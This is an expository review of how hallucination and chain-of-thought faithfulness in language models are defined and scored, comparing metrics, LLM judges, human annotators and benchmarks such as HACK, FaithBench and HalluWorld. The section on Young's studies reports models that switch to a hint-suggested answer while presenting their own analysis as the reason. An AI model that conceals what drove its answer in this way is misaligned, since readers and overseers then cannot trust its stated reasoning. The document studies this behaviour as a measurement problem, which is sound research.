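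A right answer may also be luck. A model that picks at random among four plausible answers has a 94% chance of being right at least once in ten attempts, since 1 − 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.94. Kim and colleagues show that their rephrasings do not make the right answer more likely on average, which is good evidence that the rephrasings contain no hints. But this does not distinguish unreliable knowledge from lucky guesses. For half of the semantic illusions, Gemma answered no more than 17% of the rephrasings correctly, and Llama no more than 13%.

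### Testing 14 methods

Kim and colleagues used their labels to re-examine 14 published methods for detecting or correcting hallucinations, with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. The methods received only the original questions. These are the average results for methods that rely on estimates of the model's uncertainty:

| | Confabulation | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
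| Errors missed, three instructions | 34.2% | 35.6% | 22.9% |
| Errors missed, with the fourth | 50.4% | 35.9% | 30.8% |
| Detected errors corrected, three instructions | 3.9% | 29.5% | 0.0% |
| Detected errors corrected, with the fourth | 2.2% | 30.4% | 0.4% |

These methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected and hardly any confabulations. Methods that supplied outside knowledge corrected about 20% of confabulations.

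One objection is that the definition guarantees this difference, because it counts an error as a confabulation only if no rephrasing could correct it. Kim and colleagues answer that the methods had no access to the rephrasings, and that the difference also appears for methods that do not use rephrasing. This shows that the labels can predict which errors can be corrected. But the labels also separate questions that a model sometimes gets right from those it never gets right, so any method that relies on the model's own knowledge should do worse on confabulations.

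The evidence on detection is weaker. The methods missed expressed uncertainty least often, but the standard deviations of their miss rates, 21 to 34 percentage points, exceed every difference between the three types. Kim and colleagues also suggest choosing the detection signal according to the type of error. Uncertainty in the model's wording worked best for detecting expressed uncertainty, and signals from its internal activity worked best for confabulations. However, they tested only two methods based on wording and four based on internal activity.

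Kim and colleagues also treat it as a failure when a detector flags expressed uncertainty, because their definition of hallucination excludes such uncertainty. A researcher who counts any factual error as a hallucination would call the flag a success. With the fourth instruction, Kim and colleagues' own reasoning should often make the flag a success too, since most of these cases seem to have begun with a confident false answer, the kind of error they want detectors to find.

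### Certainty inside the model

Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, also separate knowledge from confidence, but they count errors at every level of confidence as hallucinations. They measure certainty with a numerical score, such as the probability that the model gives to its answer, so a sentence that sounds confident can still count as uncertain. Their two distinctions produce four types of hallucination:

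| | High certainty | Low certainty |
|---|---|---|
| Model has the knowledge | Certainty misalignment | Hesitation |
| Model lacks the knowledge | Uninformed guess | Informed hedging |

Suppose a model answers "Alvin Goldman" without any warning but gives that answer a low probability. Simhi and colleagues would call this hesitation or informed hedging, depending on what the model knows. Kim and colleagues would call it confident because of its wording. Simhi and colleagues count any answer that differs from the one in the dataset as a hallucination, so their rule, taken literally, would also count "I don't know" as one.

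To test what a model knows, Kim and colleagues start with an error and look for a rephrasing that produces the right answer, while Simhi and colleagues start with questions the model consistently answers correctly and look for an equivalent prompt that makes it fail. A question that a model gets right in only one of ten attempts could produce a semantic illusion, but that result would not meet Simhi and colleagues' standard for knowledge.

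To check this standard, they used *steering*, which changes a model's internal activity while it produces an answer. Steering adds no new facts, so it should help only if the model already has the knowledge. It reduced hallucinations by up to 22% on questions where their test had found knowledge, and by less than 8% where the test had not. This supports the distinction, although the test may have missed knowledge the model had for some questions in the second group.

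Simhi and colleagues worry most about certainty misalignment, in which a model has the right answer but gives a wrong one with high certainty. It occurred in 9% to 43% of cases, and existing methods for reducing hallucinations performed disproportionately badly on it. Telling the model to abstain when its certainty is low would not prevent these errors.

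## How scoring methods disagree on the same outputs

After settling on a definition, an evaluator has to apply it to hundreds or thousands of outputs. Some use a formula or a trained model, while others write instructions for a language model or human annotators. Each method has its own working definition of an error, which may differ from the one in the evaluator's paper.

### What each method counts as an error

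| Method | How it works | What it treats as an error |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap (ROUGE, BLEU) | Counts the words that an output shares with a reference text | Wording unlike the reference |
| Embedding similarity (BERTScore) | Compares a language model's numerical representations of the words | Meaning unlike the reference |
| Entailment model | Predicts whether the output follows from the reference | Anything that does not follow |
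| Question answering (Q²) | Turns details of the output into questions and looks up the answers in the source | A detail for which the source gives a different answer or none |
| LLM judge | Follows a prompt | Whatever the prompt describes, as the model interprets it |
| Human annotators | Follow guidelines | Whatever the guidelines describe, as the annotators interpret them |

ROUGE-L, a common version of ROUGE, finds the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, allowing gaps. If this series has *L* words, the output has *n* and the reference has *m*, then

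ROUGE-L (F1) = 2*L* / (*n* + *m*)

Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, follow earlier work in labelling an answer as a hallucination if it scores below 0.3. They give three examples of how this goes wrong, for which the formula gives these scores:

| Question | Reference answer | Model's answer | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When was *Pride and Prejudice* written? | 1813 | "Pride and Prejudice was written by Jane Austen and published in 1813." | 2/13 = 0.15 | Hallucination |
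| What is one element a topographic map shows? | Relief | Elevation | 0 | Hallucination |
| How many episodes are in season 14 of *Grey's Anatomy*? | 24 episodes | 23 episodes | 2/4 = 0.50 | Correct |

All three labels are wrong. If the reference is a single word, any answer of six or more words scores below 0.3, even if it contains that word.

The other methods would make different mistakes. An embedding score might accept "elevation", but it would probably also accept "23 episodes", because words for similar numbers tend to have similar representations. An entailment model should catch the wrong number, but with only "1813" as a reference, it would have no basis for accepting that Jane Austen wrote the novel. A question-answering method can miss a false detail if none of its questions covers it.

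### ROUGE against human judgement

Janiak and colleagues had three people label 200 answers that Mistral 7B, a small open model, gave to real Google search questions. ROUGE and an LLM judge, GPT-4o mini, each flagged 96% of the answers that the annotators considered wrong. But only 40% of the answers ROUGE flagged were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge flagged.

The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so these figures do not show how accurate either method is on ordinary answers. An appendix describes the sample as consisting of such disagreements, but that cannot be quite right, because each method would then have missed every error that the other caught.

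The two methods also give very different results on the full set of 3,610 questions. This table shows the share of answers that each method counted as correct, with and without five sample questions and answers in the prompt:

| Model and prompt | ROUGE | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, no examples | 7.8% | 39.0% |
| Mistral, five examples | 20.9% | 35.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no examples | 24.2% | 43.2% |
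| Llama 3.1 8B, five examples | 28.1% | 29.2% |

With the examples, both models were more accurate as measured by ROUGE but less accurate as measured by the judge. The sample answers were only a few words long, so they probably taught the models to answer briefly, which raises a ROUGE score whether or not the answer is right. Part of Llama's decline under the judge comes from refusals, which Janiak and colleagues count as hallucinations. Llama refused 692 questions with the examples and 139 without them. Its accuracy on the questions it attempted also fell, from about 45% to 36%.

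Researchers also use ROUGE labels to test hallucination detectors, which can give a high score to a detector that measures something other than hallucination. On Mistral's answers to these questions, answer length alone had an AUROC of 0.93 with ROUGE labels, the best of nine detectors, but only 0.63 with the judge's labels. The AUROC of perplexity, which is higher when a model gives its own words lower probability, fell from 0.85 to 0.58. Janiak and colleagues report this as a 45.9% drop because they divide by the lower figure. Dividing by the higher figure, as is usual, gives 31%.

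### Six types of metric on the same answers

Newer metrics do not agree with one another much better. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared six types of metric on four datasets, with 37 models and five ways of choosing a model's next word. They tested word overlap, embedding similarity, question answering, a set of trained graders called UniEval, two classifiers (one of them an LLM judge), and an ensemble of five of the scores.

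The models, which include OPT and Llama 2, are now dated. The paper calls its judge GPT-4, but it was GPT-4o mini, which is also dated. The study is therefore better evidence about the metrics than about how well a current judge would perform.

Correlations between the metrics were mostly weak. On one group of dialogue datasets, UniEval's consistency score even had a moderate negative correlation with the judge's verdicts. The metrics also varied in how well they matched existing labels on five sets of responses. The published averages range from 0.50 to 0.74, but they mix two scales:

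- **Weighted F1** applies to yes-or-no verdicts. It averages the F1 for hallucinated responses and the F1 for the others, weighted by how many there are of each.
- **PRAUC**, the area under the precision-recall curve, applies to continuous scores and covers every possible threshold.

An appendix gives weighted F1 for all of them:

| Metric | Published average | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | 0.74 (F1) | 0.74 |
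| Ensemble | 0.72 (PRAUC) | 0.73 |
| Q² | 0.68 (PRAUC) | 0.57 |
| Critic, an entailment model trained on dialogue | 0.67 (F1) | 0.67 |
| Embedding similarity to the source | 0.65 (PRAUC) | 0.66 |
| UniEval consistency | 0.50 (PRAUC) | 0.54 |

On a single scale, Q² drops from third place to fifth. The sets were also labelled differently. Human annotators labelled the three sets of dialogue responses. The other two sets come from HaluEval, which combines correct responses with hallucinated ones that ChatGPT wrote for the dataset, so its labels record how each response was produced.

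A metric can also score well while barely distinguishing hallucinations from other responses. UniEval's consistency score had a weighted F1 of 0.75 on one dialogue dataset, where it flagged 2,949 of 2,950 responses as hallucinations. About 83% of the responses were hallucinations, so flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.91 for hallucinations and 0 for the rest, or about 0.75 when weighted by class size. The ensemble that Kulkarni and colleagues recommend flagged the same number of responses on this dataset.

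This calculation also casts doubt on the result for Q², which scored 0.40 on the same dataset. Kulkarni and colleagues report choosing, for each continuous metric, the threshold that maximised weighted F1. A threshold that flagged every response would have scored 0.75, so they cannot have used the best threshold for Q².

The scoring methods also disagreed about abstentions. Google's Gemma models often declined to answer. They scored low on similarity to the source because a refusal has little in common with it, but they scored well with Critic and the LLM judge because a refusal makes no false claim. An evaluator who used only the similarity score would conclude that Gemma hallucinated heavily.

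The LLM judge applies its own implicit definition of hallucination. Its prompt lists five ways a response can relate to the reference, and Kulkarni and colleagues count two of them as hallucination: conflicting with the reference, and containing everything in the reference plus something more, even if the response is fully consistent with it. They apply this rule to TruthfulQA, where they intend to measure factuality, so a correct answer with an extra true detail can count as a hallucination.

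### Three classifiers for 10,276 reasoning traces

Measurements of explanation faithfulness depend on the scoring method as well. For *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure*, Richard Young took 10,276 chains of thought in which one of 12 open models had switched to a wrong answer that a hint suggested. Three classifiers decided whether each one acknowledged the hint:

- **Search patterns.** A set of 38 patterns looked for phrases such as "the professor suggested". By this method, 74.4% of the chains were faithful.
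- **A pipeline.** The same patterns ran first, and three language models then voted on the chains without a match. This method gave 82.6%.
- **A single LLM judge.** Claude Sonnet 4 read every chain, and labelled 69.7% as faithful.

The figure for the search patterns is uncertain. It matches Young's results by model, but the results by hint type imply about 81.9%, which would nearly equal the pipeline's figure.

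Some models changed places depending on the classifier:

| Model | Pipeline | Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 98.9% (1st) | 68.3% (7th) |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.6% (2nd) | 89.9% (1st) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% (4th) | 74.8% (5th) |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 71.9% (9th) | 81.0% (3rd) |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 37.1% (12th) | 39.7% (12th) |

Someone choosing a model for faithful reasoning would pick Qwen based on the pipeline's results but might not consider it based on Sonnet's. The two rankings still have a correlation of 0.67, and both put Seed-1.6-Flash last.

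An earlier study by Chen and colleagues reported a rate of 39% for DeepSeek-R1, far below either of Young's figures. The classifier and the hints could both have contributed to the gap. The hints in *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), which describes the original experiment, are more explicit than Chen and colleagues', so models may have found them easier to mention.

### Cohen's kappa

Counting how often two classifiers agree can be misleading, because they will sometimes agree by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, then

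κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

The pipeline and Sonnet disagreed most about the professor hints, which Young calls sycophancy hints. Their verdicts on these 2,034 chains were:

| | Sonnet: faithful | Sonnet: unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| **Pipeline: faithful** | 1,095 | 883 |
| **Pipeline: unfaithful** | 2 | 54 |

They agreed on 1,095 + 54 = 1,149 chains, so *p*ₒ = 1,149/2,034 = 0.565. The pipeline labelled 97.2% of the chains as faithful and Sonnet 53.9%. If their verdicts were independent, both would say "faithful" with probability 0.972 × 0.539, and both would say "unfaithful" with probability 0.028 × 0.461. Adding these gives *p*ₑ = 0.537, so

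κ = (0.565 − 0.537) / (1 − 0.537) = 0.06

The two methods agreed on more than half of the chains, barely more than expected by chance. For hints about an automated grading system, kappa was 0.42.

The pipeline also labeled all but 2 of Sonnet's 1,097 "faithful" chains as faithful. Given how often each method used that label, kappa could not have exceeded about 0.064, so a value near zero does not mean the verdicts were unrelated. Sonnet seems to have applied a much stricter standard than the pipeline.

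### Mention and dependence

Young explains the difference as one between *mention* and *dependence*. The search patterns test whether the chain mentions the hint, while Sonnet judged whether the chain presents the hint as a reason for the answer. Suppose a model's chain includes the professor's suggestion of B, followed by a chemistry analysis that also reaches B. The mention standard counts this chain as faithful because it refers to the professor, but Sonnet labels it unfaithful because it presents the model's own analysis as the reason for the answer.

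Young considers both readings defensible. I think Sonnet's verdict is usually closer to explanation faithfulness as researchers define it. Every chain in the study comes from a case where the model changed its answer to match the hint, so a claim to have reached that answer independently is probably false. The mention still helps readers, who learn that the hint was there and can suspect its influence.

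The different standards explain most of the disagreement over sycophancy hints. The search patterns alone matched 96.8% of those chains, and the vote by three language models raised the pipeline's total only to 97.3%. So nearly all of the 883 chains that only the pipeline classified as faithful must have passed because they contained a matching phrase.

They do not explain the 722 chains, across all types of hint, that only Sonnet called faithful. These chains contained no matching phrase, so the three language models voted on them, using the same prompt about dependence that Young gave Sonnet. The verdicts may differ partly because the three models were given at most 4,000 characters of each chain, and many chains were much longer. Some of Sonnet's verdicts also seem generous. For example, it accepted a remark that an answer fitted the "expected format" as a reference to a hint in the question's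 metadata.

Young had no human labels for the chains and checked the classifiers only against one another. The study shows that the rates differ and gives a good idea of why, but it cannot show how often each classifier misapplied its own standard.

The rate also depends on whether the evaluator reads the reasoning text or the final answer. Using simple keyword lists, Young found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%.

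### Separating a different definition from a mistake

Two scoring methods can disagree because they measure different things, or because at least one of them makes mistakes. An experiment can separate these causes if it gives the same judge two definitions and compares both sets of verdicts with human labels. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, did this with 900 answers from three small models to questions with short reference answers. For a reference *R* and the claims *c* in an answer, the two definitions are:

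- **Reference faithfulness:** the answer is a hallucination if *R* does not support at least one *c*.
- **Factual correctness:** the answer is a hallucination if at least one *c* contradicts *R*, or is a specific factual claim that is false.

The definitions mainly conflict over true additions, as when the reference is "Blue" and the answer specifies the shade.

The human annotators applied the second definition. Each LLM judge labelled the answers twice, once with a prompt for each definition. This table shows the judges' kappa with the human labels on the 300 answers from Mistral 7B:

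| Judge | Prompt for reference faithfulness | Prompt for factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 | 0.63 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.28 | 0.22 |

With the first prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers, including 144 that the annotators had accepted. That prompt told it to count any unsupported claim, and Mistral's answers were usually much longer than the reference. With the second prompt, it disagreed with the annotators on 57 answers. The choice of definition therefore accounts for about 60% of the original disagreement, and the rest comes from mistakes by the judge or the annotators.

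Llama-3-8B shows the opposite problem. It passed a test of the second, better definition on simple cases, but could not apply it reliably to Mistral's real answers, where it missed 117 of the 153 hallucinations.

Claude Opus 4.7 gave similar results with both prompts. It seems to have accepted many true additions even when the prompt told it to flag them, though Valjakka and colleagues did not establish why. If so, it agreed well with the annotators under the first prompt partly because it did not follow that prompt literally.

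Two more tests support the explanation based on definitions. Because the second prompt was longer and included a decision tree, the researchers tried a short version of it and a structured version of the first. Agreement improved when the definition changed, but not when only the format did. When they removed the additional material from some answers, the first prompt's false alarm rate fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

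Against the same labels, an entailment model with its standard threshold raised 155 false alarms and missed 1 hallucination among the Llama answers, as expected of a method that rejects everything the reference does not support. ROUGE-L mostly missed hallucinations, whereas in Janiak and colleagues' study it mostly raised false alarms. The results differ because Valjakka and colleagues tuned the ROUGE-L threshold to match the human labels, which lowered it from the usual 0.3 to as little as 0.03.

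Their experiment has one gap. Nobody labelled the answers for reference faithfulness, so it cannot show how accurately the judges applied the first definition.

### Mistakes under a shared definition

Scoring methods still disagree when they share a definition. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) compared five models that judge whether a document fully supports a claim against human labels for the same question. The disagreements are therefore mostly mistakes by the models or the annotators.

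Two of the models, GPT-4 Turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, had almost the same average accuracy (76.2% and 77.4%) but often flagged different claims. On 5 of 14 datasets, they agreed on fewer than half of the claims that either one flagged. An engineer looking for patterns in a system's errors would get a different set of errors from each model.

Methods with the same accuracy can also give very different error rates. On summaries of media interviews, GPT-4 Turbo underestimated the remaining room for improvement by 12.3 percentage points, while another scorer overestimated it by 11.2 points. A scorer that wrongly rejects many supported claims will overestimate the error rate, and one that wrongly accepts many unsupported claims will underestimate it.

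Godbole and Jia also checked whether the scorers could tell which systems differ significantly. GPT-4 Turbo misjudged about 26% of system pairs and Bespoke-MiniCheck about 20%. In each case, the scorer either found a difference where the human labels showed none or missed one that the labels showed. No scorer ranked a significantly worse system above a better one.

The scorers tended to accept unsupported claims that repeated much of the document's wording, and to reject supported claims that paraphrased it heavily. Their judgments therefore depended partly on word overlap, although they were meant to test support. Scorers that processed a long document in pieces also rejected claims that combined facts from distant parts of it.

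### When people disagree

All of these comparisons treat human labels as the standard, but people disagree too. Valjakka and colleagues' two annotators gave different labels to 29 of 300 answers, for a kappa of 0.81. Agreement is often lower for longer texts. Durmus, He and Diab (2020), in *FEQA*, noted that annotators agree relatively little about whether summaries are faithful. The researchers split the task into simpler questions, starting with whether the sentence made sense. If it was unfaithful, annotators said whether the information was absent from the document or conflicted with it. The paper called only the first a "hallucination" and the second a "contradiction".

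Expert labels are also an imperfect standard. In *STORYSUMM* (2024), a study of story summaries, experts found errors in 19 summaries that the original annotators had called faithful, but missed errors in 11 that the annotators had caught. Agreement between the original labels and two alternative sets of labels was low, with a kappa of 0.2 to 0.4.

Two annotators can disagree and both be right when a sentence has more than one meaning. In *Faithful, Unfaithful or Ambiguous?* (2025), linguists marked ambiguities that would affect whether a summary sentence counts as faithful. Two experts then made the final decisions, and the reported kappa was about 0.73. A separate label for ambiguous cases keeps them from looking like mistakes, but annotators then have to agree on what is ambiguous.

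Annotators may also apply a different rule from the one in the definition. Most definitions make a summary unfaithful if any sentence in it is unsupported. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, suspected that annotators who give one label to a whole summary accept it if most of it is right. The researchers had five language models label each sentence as faithful (1) or unfaithful (0), then combined the labels by taking either the minimum, which follows the strict rule, or the average. A summary with one unfaithful sentence out of three scores 0 by the minimum and 0.67 by the average.

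On two of four datasets, the average correlated better with the whole-summary labels for all five models, and on the other two, for three of the five. The researchers then checked some summaries labeled "faithful" in which all five models had flagged the same sentence. They judged 61 of the 78 flagged sentences to be unfaithful.

HaluEval gives the clearest statistical result but is probably the weakest evidence about annotators. If its summaries resemble the responses that Kulkarni and colleagues describe, a summary is labeled "faithful" because it is the original from the news site, not because anyone checked it. Original summaries often contain unsupported material, as Maynez and colleagues found with the BBC's. The other dataset on which all five models agreed does not have this problem, but its results are less precise.

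If annotators average their judgment over a whole summary, a scorer that ignores one bad sentence in a long summary could match human labels better than a scorer that applies the written definition correctly. High agreement with human labels would then be a reason to doubt that the scorer measures what its developers say it does.

In *FaithBench*, annotators label a hallucination "benign" if it is clearly unsupported but readers would accept it, "questionable" if people might reasonably disagree about it, and "unwanted" otherwise. The 11 annotators, most of them experts on hallucination, first worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. After they discussed their differences, agreement on clear cases reached 0.75 on a scale similar to kappa, but it was only 0.58 when questionable cases counted as a separate category.

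The ranking of models can depend on which labels count. If only unwanted hallucinations count, 49% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's summaries contain one, compared with 64% for the much smaller Phi-3-mini. If all three kinds count, the figures are 84% and 79%, and Phi-3-mini does better. The second gap is only about three summaries, and the benchmark consists of unusually difficult cases. But Claude's result depends heavily on the benign category, which was the most serious label for 21% of its summaries.

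## Stating the operational definition before measuring

The *FaithBench* results show that a defensible change in what counts as a hallucination can reverse a ranking. An evaluator who has seen both rankings can pick the one they prefer and still give a good reason for it. One remedy is to write down an *operational definition* before measuring. It defines a term by the procedure for deciding whether the term applies, for example "a claim is a hallucination if two annotators who read only the article agree that the article does not support it".

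Readers learn little about a model from a hallucination rate of 30% until they know how it was measured, because another reasonable procedure might have given 10%. If the evaluator also chose the procedure after seeing the results, the rate partly reflects what they hoped to find.

### Choosing the procedure after the results

Suppose two summarisers are equally good, and the developer of one compares them using three procedures, each with an even chance of favouring the developer's system. If the procedures are independent, the chance that at least one favours it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. Real procedures overlap, which lowers the figure, but a reader who sees only the favourable result cannot correct for the others.

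*P-hacking* means trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. *Large Language Model Hacking* (2025) describes a similar problem at an earlier stage, when researchers use a language model to label their data. They choose the model, the prompt, the settings and the rule that turns the model's output into categories, and some combinations lead to false conclusions, whether or not the researchers intend it. An evaluator who uses an LLM judge to count hallucinations makes the same choices.

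*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) proposes a strict safeguard. The researcher registers the whole configuration, then runs it on the first eligible model released afterwards, so nobody can tune the prompt to a model that does not exist yet. When counting hallucinations, however, the rate could change even without tuning, because a new judge may interpret the same prompt differently, as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 seem to have done in Valjakka and colleagues' experiment.

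Annotators will also meet cases that the definition does not cover. An evaluator can deal with many of these by testing the definition on a small sample, revising it, and publishing it before labelling the rest. If the definition needs changing after that, the evaluator can report the rate under both versions.

### A statement for an imagined summariser

Suppose a developer wants to test a system that summarises news articles. A sufficient statement would fix at least six things:

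| Choice | The developer's statement |
|---|---|
| Reference | The article, and nothing else. Annotators may not look anything up. |
| Relation | A claim passes if the article entails it, whether or not the model used the article to produce it. Additions and contradictions both fail. Omissions do not count. |
| Unit | A single claim. Annotators divide each summary into claims before judging any of them. |
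| Uncertainty | A hedge is part of the claim, so "may have resigned" passes if the article reports a possible resignation. Refusals neither pass nor fail. |
| Judge | Two annotators with published guidelines, and a third to settle disagreements. |
| Denominator | All claims in the summaries that the model wrote. The developer reports refusals separately. |

The rule on hedges could reasonably be different. Liu and colleagues also want evaluators to distinguish "X is true" from "X is likely true", but they would count the second only if the model gave a testable figure, such as a 70% probability.

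Now suppose the developer runs the test on 500 articles. The model refuses 20 and writes 480 summaries, which contain 3,360 claims. The annotators find 168 unsupported claims in 120 of the summaries, and 42 of those claims contradict the article. By the developer's statement, the hallucination rate is 168 of 3,360, or 5%. The same labels also give these rates:

- 1.25% of claims contradict the article (42 of 3,360).
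- 25% of summaries contain an unsupported claim (120 of 480).
- 24% of articles led to a summary with an unsupported claim (120 of 500).

The developer could call any of these the hallucination rate in a press release. Publishing the statement first commits the developer to one of them before anyone knows which is lowest.

### Proposals for reporting

Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, borrow a four-level scheme from the social sciences. For the summariser, the *background concept* is hallucination in general, and the *systematized concept* is a claim that the article does not entail. The *measurement instrument* consists of the annotators and their guidelines, and the *measurements* are the labels they give to individual claims. They think machine-learning researchers tend to go straight from the background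 concept to an instrument. This would explain why so many papers measure hallucination without defining it.

Their later paper, *Position* (2025), argues that separating the levels lets more people take part in debates about the concept. For example, a doctor who knows nothing about LLM judges could still object that a definition ignores omissions. *AI-Assisted Systematization for Evaluating GenAI Systems* (2026) provides a template for writing out the systematized concept and a worksheet for checking it. Evaluators can then base a judge's instructions on that concept.

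Young's proposals in *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* mainly concern the instrument. He recommends four practices for studies of chains of thought:

- Describe the classifier precisely, including the full prompt of any LLM judge.
- Report a range of rates instead of a single figure.
- Apply at least two classifiers to the same data.
- Be cautious about comparing rates from papers that used different classifiers.

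Cost is a poor reason to use only one classifier, since Claude Sonnet 4 labelled all 10,276 of Young's chains for $48.99. Reporting a range is more questionable. A rate of mention and a rate of dependence measure different quantities, so the range between them is not a margin of error. Reporting two rates with separate names would be more informative.

Liu and colleagues want benchmark designers to state the reference world, what the model can see of it, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. They ask the same of companies that build applications, which should decide whether their own database, the retrieved documents or the live state of a system takes precedence. Judging existing benchmarks by these requirements, they rate FavaBench fairly well because its retrieval logs record what the model could see. They find some cases in HaluEval ambiguous because neither the reference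 nor the model's view of it is clear.

### Worlds with known answers

Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026), in *HalluWorld*, put this approach into practice with three kinds of environment, where the correct answers are meant to follow from the environment itself:

- **Grid.** A model answers 839 questions about 33 game levels containing objects, doors, fire and floods. The program that runs the game works out the answers.
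- **Chess.** The researchers take positions from real puzzles and play 14 random legal moves, so that the model cannot rely on familiar games. Chess software answers the 350 questions.
- **Terminal.** The model reads the record of an agent working on a Linux computer and answers questions about its files and commands. There are 529 questions from 110 software tasks.

Some questions only require the model to read its current input. Others require it to remember earlier observations, predict the effects of an action, combine information or recognise that it cannot determine the answer.

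Strong models rarely misread what they could see but often failed to predict what would happen next. In the grid, GPT-5.5 got 0.4% of the reading questions and 25.3% of the cause-and-effect questions wrong. When Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned at length, its error rate fell from 3.7% to 1.7% on reading but rose from 20.1% to 25.2% on cause and effect.

GPT-4o-mini's error rate in the grid also depended on the format of the reference. It was 18.8% when the model received a list of objects and 39.5% when it received a map drawn in text characters. Researchers should therefore specify the format when they state the reference.

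The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the share of questions that a model gets wrong, but its paper's definition of hallucination counts only false claims. If a model correctly guesses that a room it has not seen contains a key, the claim is true in the reference world, but the benchmark marks it as a hallucination because the expected answer is "can't determine". A model that answers "can't determine" when it could have known the answer would presumably also count as hallucinating, although it has said nothing false about the room.

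The labels in the terminal tasks also depend on a language model. GPT-5.4 wrote the questions from records of changes to the files and rated whether each question had a clear answer. A computer rule then marks the responses, but it cannot correct a bad question.

### Whether artificial worlds predict ordinary use

A test has *external validity* if its results hold outside the setting in which researchers developed it. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) stresses this property and the related one of predicting future performance. HalluWorld's own results give some reason for doubt, because a model's error rate in one environment can be a poor guide to its rate in another:

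| Model | Grid | Chess (board only) | Terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, with reasoning | 5.0% | 0.3% | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, with reasoning | 6.4% | 24.7% | 15.7% |
| o3 | 6.8% | 2.0% | 10.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 9.3% | 44.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-4o | 12.6% | 62.9% | 38.4% |

GPT-5.5 ranks first in every environment, so the environments have something in common. But Claude Opus 4.6 and o3 are almost level in the grid, while in chess Claude makes about 12 times as many errors as o3. Results differ even more between environments on questions that a model should decline to answer. GLM-5 got none of these wrong in the grid but 33.7% wrong in the terminal, and GPT-5.5's error rate rose from 0.1% to 23.1%. Testing only the grid would have suggested that these models abstain when they should.

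Artificial worlds let researchers change one factor at a time. On one grid level, for example, Claude Opus 4.6 made more errors with an accurate notice board (42.0%) than with no notice board (28.4%). Researchers would struggle to isolate such an effect in ordinary conversations. Artificial worlds are good for finding weaknesses and their causes, but a low error rate there is weak evidence that a model will be reliable in real work.

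### Clear procedures that measure the wrong thing

The rule that an answer is a hallucination if its ROUGE-L score is below 0.3 is explicit, and anyone who applies it will get the same labels. It is also a bad rule, because it counts "elevation" as a hallucination when the reference answer is "relief". It lacks *construct validity*, the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after.

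*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) describes two ways a measure can go wrong. It may cover only part of the concept, as when a hallucination test checks names and dates but ignores invented causes. Something irrelevant may also affect the score, as when a test requires a strict answer format and a model fails because of its punctuation. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023) adds that turning a complex concept into a test always loses some information, so an overly narrow operational definition can produce misleading results.

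Researchers cannot observe a concept like faithfulness directly, so they check whether a measure behaves as it should. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) summarises the classic account by the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, in which a valid measure should agree with other measures of the same concept (*convergent validity*) and be distinguishable from measures of different concepts (*discriminant validity*). Janiak and colleagues' ROUGE labels had poor discriminant validity because they largely tracked answer length. *The Measurement Revolution?* also warns that AI can now draft scoring rules easily but cannot determine which rule suits the research question.

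Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of these, 78.2% defined what they measured, compared with 42.7% of the hallucination papers in Narayanan Venkit and colleagues' audit. But 47.8% of the definitions were contested, so about 41% of all benchmarks had a widely accepted definition. Just over half (53.4%) gave evidence that they measured what they were meant to, and 16.0% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. These percentages are approximate, since reviewers who independently read the same 46 papers agreed only moderately.

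Bean and colleagues' checklist starts with a precise operational definition, followed by its scope and any parts that need separate scores. They also suggest stating what a concept excludes if researchers disagree about it. For a summariser, for example, it would help to know whether a true statement that isn't in the source text counts as a hallucination. Under the last item, designers should justify their choice of task and score, which is hard to do without a definition to compare them with.

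### Bridgman and his critics

The demand for operational definitions owes much to the physicist Percy Bridgman. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009), he created pressures so high that every existing gauge broke down, and he had to ask what "pressure" meant when nobody could measure it. In 1927 he wrote that a concept is "synonymous with the corresponding set of operations". On this definition, the distance to a goal post and the distance to a star are strictly two concepts of length, because people measure them in different ways. Bridgman allowed them to share a name only if the two methods gave the same results wherever both could be used.

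Bridgman worried mainly that scientists extend a concept to new situations without noticing that the old measurements no longer work. Something similar happened when researchers took definitions of hallucination from tasks with a source document and applied them to questions answered from memory. Bridgman's rule would also require separate names for mentioning a hint and depending on it, because Young's classifiers often disagreed about the same chain of thought.

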